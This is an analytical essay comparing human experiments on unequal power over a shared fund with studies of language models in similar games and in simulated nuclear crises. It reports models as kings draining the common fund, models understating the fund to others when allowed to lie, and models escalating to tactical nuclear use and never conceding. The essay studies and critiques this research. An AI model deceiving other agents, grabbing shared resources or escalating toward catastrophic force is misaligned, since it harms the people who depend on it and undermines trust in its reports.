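The poorer side in Hirshleifer's contest can defend itself by putting more into fighting. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, studied people who had no such defence. They put students into anonymous groups of four and gave each group a fund of $120. A player could take up to $30 from the fund, in steps of $3, but each $3 was worth only $1 to the person who took it. The four then shared whatever remained equally. A player who took *z* from a fund that ended up with *L* dollars in it earned

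*z*/3 + *L*/4

Taking $3 brings the taker $1 and costs each of the four players, including the taker, 75 cents. The taker therefore gains 25 cents overall, while the other three lose $2.25 between them. The group earns $120 if nobody takes anything and $40 if everyone takes the maximum.

In some groups all four players chose at the same time. In others, three chose first, and the fourth saw what they had taken before choosing. The $30 limit still applied if the fourth player was a "boss", but a "king" could take everything that was left. Each group played only once, so the others had no way to retaliate against a greedy king.

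### What the human kings took

The 19 groups with a king earned less than the nine groups of equals, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The eight groups with a boss did not differ significantly from the equals, though with so few groups the study could easily have missed a small effect.

The average king took about $48 of the $70 that the others had left in the fund. (Cox and colleagues report $18.16, apparently because they count from the $30 that everyone was allowed.) That works out to about $55 for the whole group, less than half of what it could have had. The king got nearly $22 and the others $11 each.

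The three players who chose first took about $17 each when a king was to follow, significantly more than players took among equals. This makes sense, because the king could take anything they left. Holding back did not seem to help, since in the games where one player moved last, the amount the first three left had no significant effect on what that player did.

Kings took much less in a second version of the game, in which the money started in the players' own hands. Each player had $10 and could pay any part of it into a group fund, where it tripled in value. The possible earnings were the same as before, and a king who cared only about money would have taken everything in both versions. But kings took only 63 cents on average, compared with $18.16 on the same scale in the first version. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, because paying into a fund is generous to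 the king, while taking even a little from a common fund makes it smaller.

In *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) had people play such games repeatedly. Unequal power again reduced the groups' earnings, especially when the money started in a common fund. The powerful player earned more than the others only in that version.

### The same game with language models

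*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts the game for language models in a simulation called SovSim. Four copies of the same model play for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the fund doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 is left, the fund is gone for good. The four players can therefore take a total of $60 each round from a full fund, and it will refill completely.

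Borah ran each of eleven models five times under each set of rules. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds. In the last column, the king also tells the others how much is in the fund before they choose, and may lie about it.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
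| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eleven, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

Among equals, nearly every model kept the fund going. Three of them earned exactly $920 in every run, which is what four players get by taking $15 each for 11 rounds and $30 each in the last.

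The fund could also survive a greedy boss. GPT-5's boss took about $30, the most it was allowed, in every round, while its three workers took only about $9 each, which kept the total just under $60. The boss earned about $26 in a normal round and each worker about $19. The bosses of DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini also took more than an equal share in at least 85% of rounds, and their funds always survived. This is a mild but stable form of domination, in which the workers took less to offset the boss's larger share.

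With a king, GPT-5's fund lasted less than four rounds on average. Its kings took about $26 in the first round, no more than its bosses had, but the other players took nearly $16 each instead of $9. In samples of the models' written reasoning that two people read for Borah, GPT-5's weaker players often seemed to think that restraint was futile when the king could take everything.

The king's extra power therefore left it worse off. A GPT-5 boss earned about $290 over a whole game, while a GPT-5 king and the three other players together earned about $185. This looks like a commitment problem. The king would have gained by promising never to take more than $30, but the rules gave it no way to make that promise binding.

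### Kings who ruined themselves

Other kings emptied the fund almost at once. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what the others had left, and the Mistral and Gemma kings took all of it in the first round. This earned them very little compared with always leaving $60 in the fund to regrow.

| What each of the others takes | King leaves $60 in the fund | King takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $35 every round | $40 once |
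| $15 | $20 every round | $25 once |

If the others take $15 each, a king in SovSim who waits until the last round to take everything earns $245 over the game, while one who takes everything in the first round earns $25. Waiting is better for any king who values the next round more than a fifth as much as this one, which means a discount factor above 0.2. That is very little patience compared with the autocrat in the earlier taxation example, who needed a discount factor of about 0.63.

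But restraint helps a player only if the others leave enough for the fund to regrow. In the first round, o4-mini's weaker players took $27 each, which left $39. Even if the king had taken nothing, the fund would have grown back to only $78, and those three players could have emptied it in the second round.

GPT-4o's king was more farsighted. It took $15 to $20 in most rounds and about $75 in the last. In the second-to-last round it wrote about keeping the fund sustainable, and in the last it wrote that this was no longer necessary. At least part of its restraint was therefore a way of earning more later, so we can't infer from it how the king would treat players it no longer needed.

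The kings who ruined themselves could apparently do the arithmetic. Borah gave six of the models separate questions about whether restraint earns more over several rounds, and each model answered at least 92% correctly. GPT-4o-mini also answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, although its kings emptied the fund in the first round.

The instructions may have contributed to this. Each player got a formula for its payoff "this month" and had to say how much it would take this month, but had no instruction to earn as much as possible over the whole game. A king who thought only about the current month would take everything. But equals thinking the same way would have taken $30 each, and most of them took about half of that. Perhaps $15, a quarter of $60, was an obvious fair share for four equals, while a king had no such figure to settle on.

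Whatever the reason, these collapses suggest poor foresight more than effective power-seeking. An agent that wanted power would have looked after the fund, because a king has no power over anyone once the fund is empty. Borah reports a strong correlation across the eleven models between how much the dominant player took and how soon the fund collapsed. But this follows almost directly from the rules, since a player who moves last and takes everything ends the game.

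To test whether the word "king" led the models to act like tyrants in a story, Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D" and ran the king game again with two models. GPT-4o-mini still emptied the fund in about one round, and GPT-4o still kept it going in all five runs. The result is more convincing because these two models behave in opposite ways. But GPT-5, Mistral and Gemma would have been a better test, because their funds survived every run with a boss and none with a king.

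### Lying about the fund

When the king could announce the size of the fund, a patient king could have used this power to exploit the others for longer. If it understated the fund enough that the others took $6 each instead of $15, it could take $42 instead of $15 and still leave $60 to regrow. This would raise its earnings from $20 a round to $29.

Borah analysed the king's announcements for six models. The king gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and five of the six models usually understated the fund. The instructions had told the king that its announcement need not be true, so this is weak evidence that these models would lie if they weren't told they could. In these six models, lying mainly moved money from the others to the king. On average, the king's share of what the others left rose from 56% to 65%, and earnings became less equal, but the fund didn't run out significantly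 sooner than with an honest king. Gemini 3.1 Flash, which was not among the six, did worse. Its fund had always survived an ordinary king but lasted only three rounds when the king could lie.

### How much weight SovSim can bear

Borah seems to misread the human average in calling GPT-4o's king the closest to human kings. GPT-4o's king took $17.40 in the first round, which Borah compares with a human average of $18.16. If $18.16 is the amount that human kings took beyond $30, they took $48.16 on average, nearly three times as much as GPT-4o's king. Human kings also had no later rounds to lose, so they faced a different choice.

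Borah ran each condition only five times. The models were set to give their most likely answer each time, and several earned exactly the same amount in all five runs, so those runs contain little more information than one. When Borah allowed more randomness, GPT-4o's king lost the fund in one run out of five, and GPT-4o-mini's kings still lost it every time.

All four players were copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how a strong model would treat a weaker one. The players couldn't talk, punish the king or act together against it. Nothing real was at stake, and all eleven models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026. I would use the results as examples of what can go wrong when one player has too much power, not to predict how often it will.

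### Unequal skill under equal rules

A model can also get a larger share because it bargains better. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), models negotiated over several turns how to split a sum of money. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the proposals to the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, it averaged 83 points, much more than an even split. In the bargaining model of war, a side with this skill would get most of what the two sides save by settling peacefully.

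*When Agents Lie* (2026) had language models play a repeated game in which each ordered a cheap or an expensive meal. Players first announced their orders but could then choose differently. A lone Llama model among four GPT models averaged 0.82 points a round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among Claude models, it averaged 0.02 to their 2.62. When the others announced the cheap meal, Llama ordered it, but they ordered the expensive one. A lone Claude model among GPT models did as well as they did because all of them ordered the expensive meal every time.

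The Llama model lost out because it trusted what the others announced. Letting it announce last didn't help. *When Agents Lie* cautions that this exploitation depends on the structure of the game, so Llama may not lose in every mixed group.

Giving one player more authority doesn't always hurt the rest. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), models sharing a resource voted on which candidate's policy should guide their harvest. Groups with elected leaders did better on both survival and welfare than groups with appointed leaders or none. Unlike Borah's kings, these leaders needed votes to gain authority, and the voters mostly chose candidates whose goal was to maximise the group's reward. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from choosing such leaders, which would not be possible if every candidate were unaligned.

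### Models in command of nuclear weapons

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 simulated crises. One state had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces. On each turn, both sides announced what they meant to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

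Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and random accidents in the simulation twice turned a smaller nuclear attack or a threat by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

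In the simplest bargaining models, a side that expects to lose has reason to make concessions. Payne's losing language models behaved more like the Melians, who refused to concede. But every game had a winner, and no real people would die if a model held out, so it had less to lose than a real leader would. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

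Having more nuclear weapons did not guarantee victory. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had a nuclear advantage of 57% to 43% but lost all four of its games against the other models, which had learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive and won six out of eight, though those games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only reason for the change. Payne concludes that strength is useless to a side if its opponents don't expect it to use that strength. That may be true between near-equals, but a side that could disarm its opponent would not need its opponent to believe its threats. The sides in these games seem to have been near-equals, since 57 to 43 is a small lead and the state with better technology had weaker conventional forces.

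Some of the crises were between a rising state and a declining one. In all of these, Payne found models arguing for action before the balance shifted or the opportunity passed, and he counts this as strong support for power transition theory. The support is weaker than it looks. In one game, Claude explained that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", so the instructions had supplied part of the argument. The models had probably also read about preventive war in their training data. They may have been repeating what strategists say about such crises, which would be little evidence of what they would do with power of their own.
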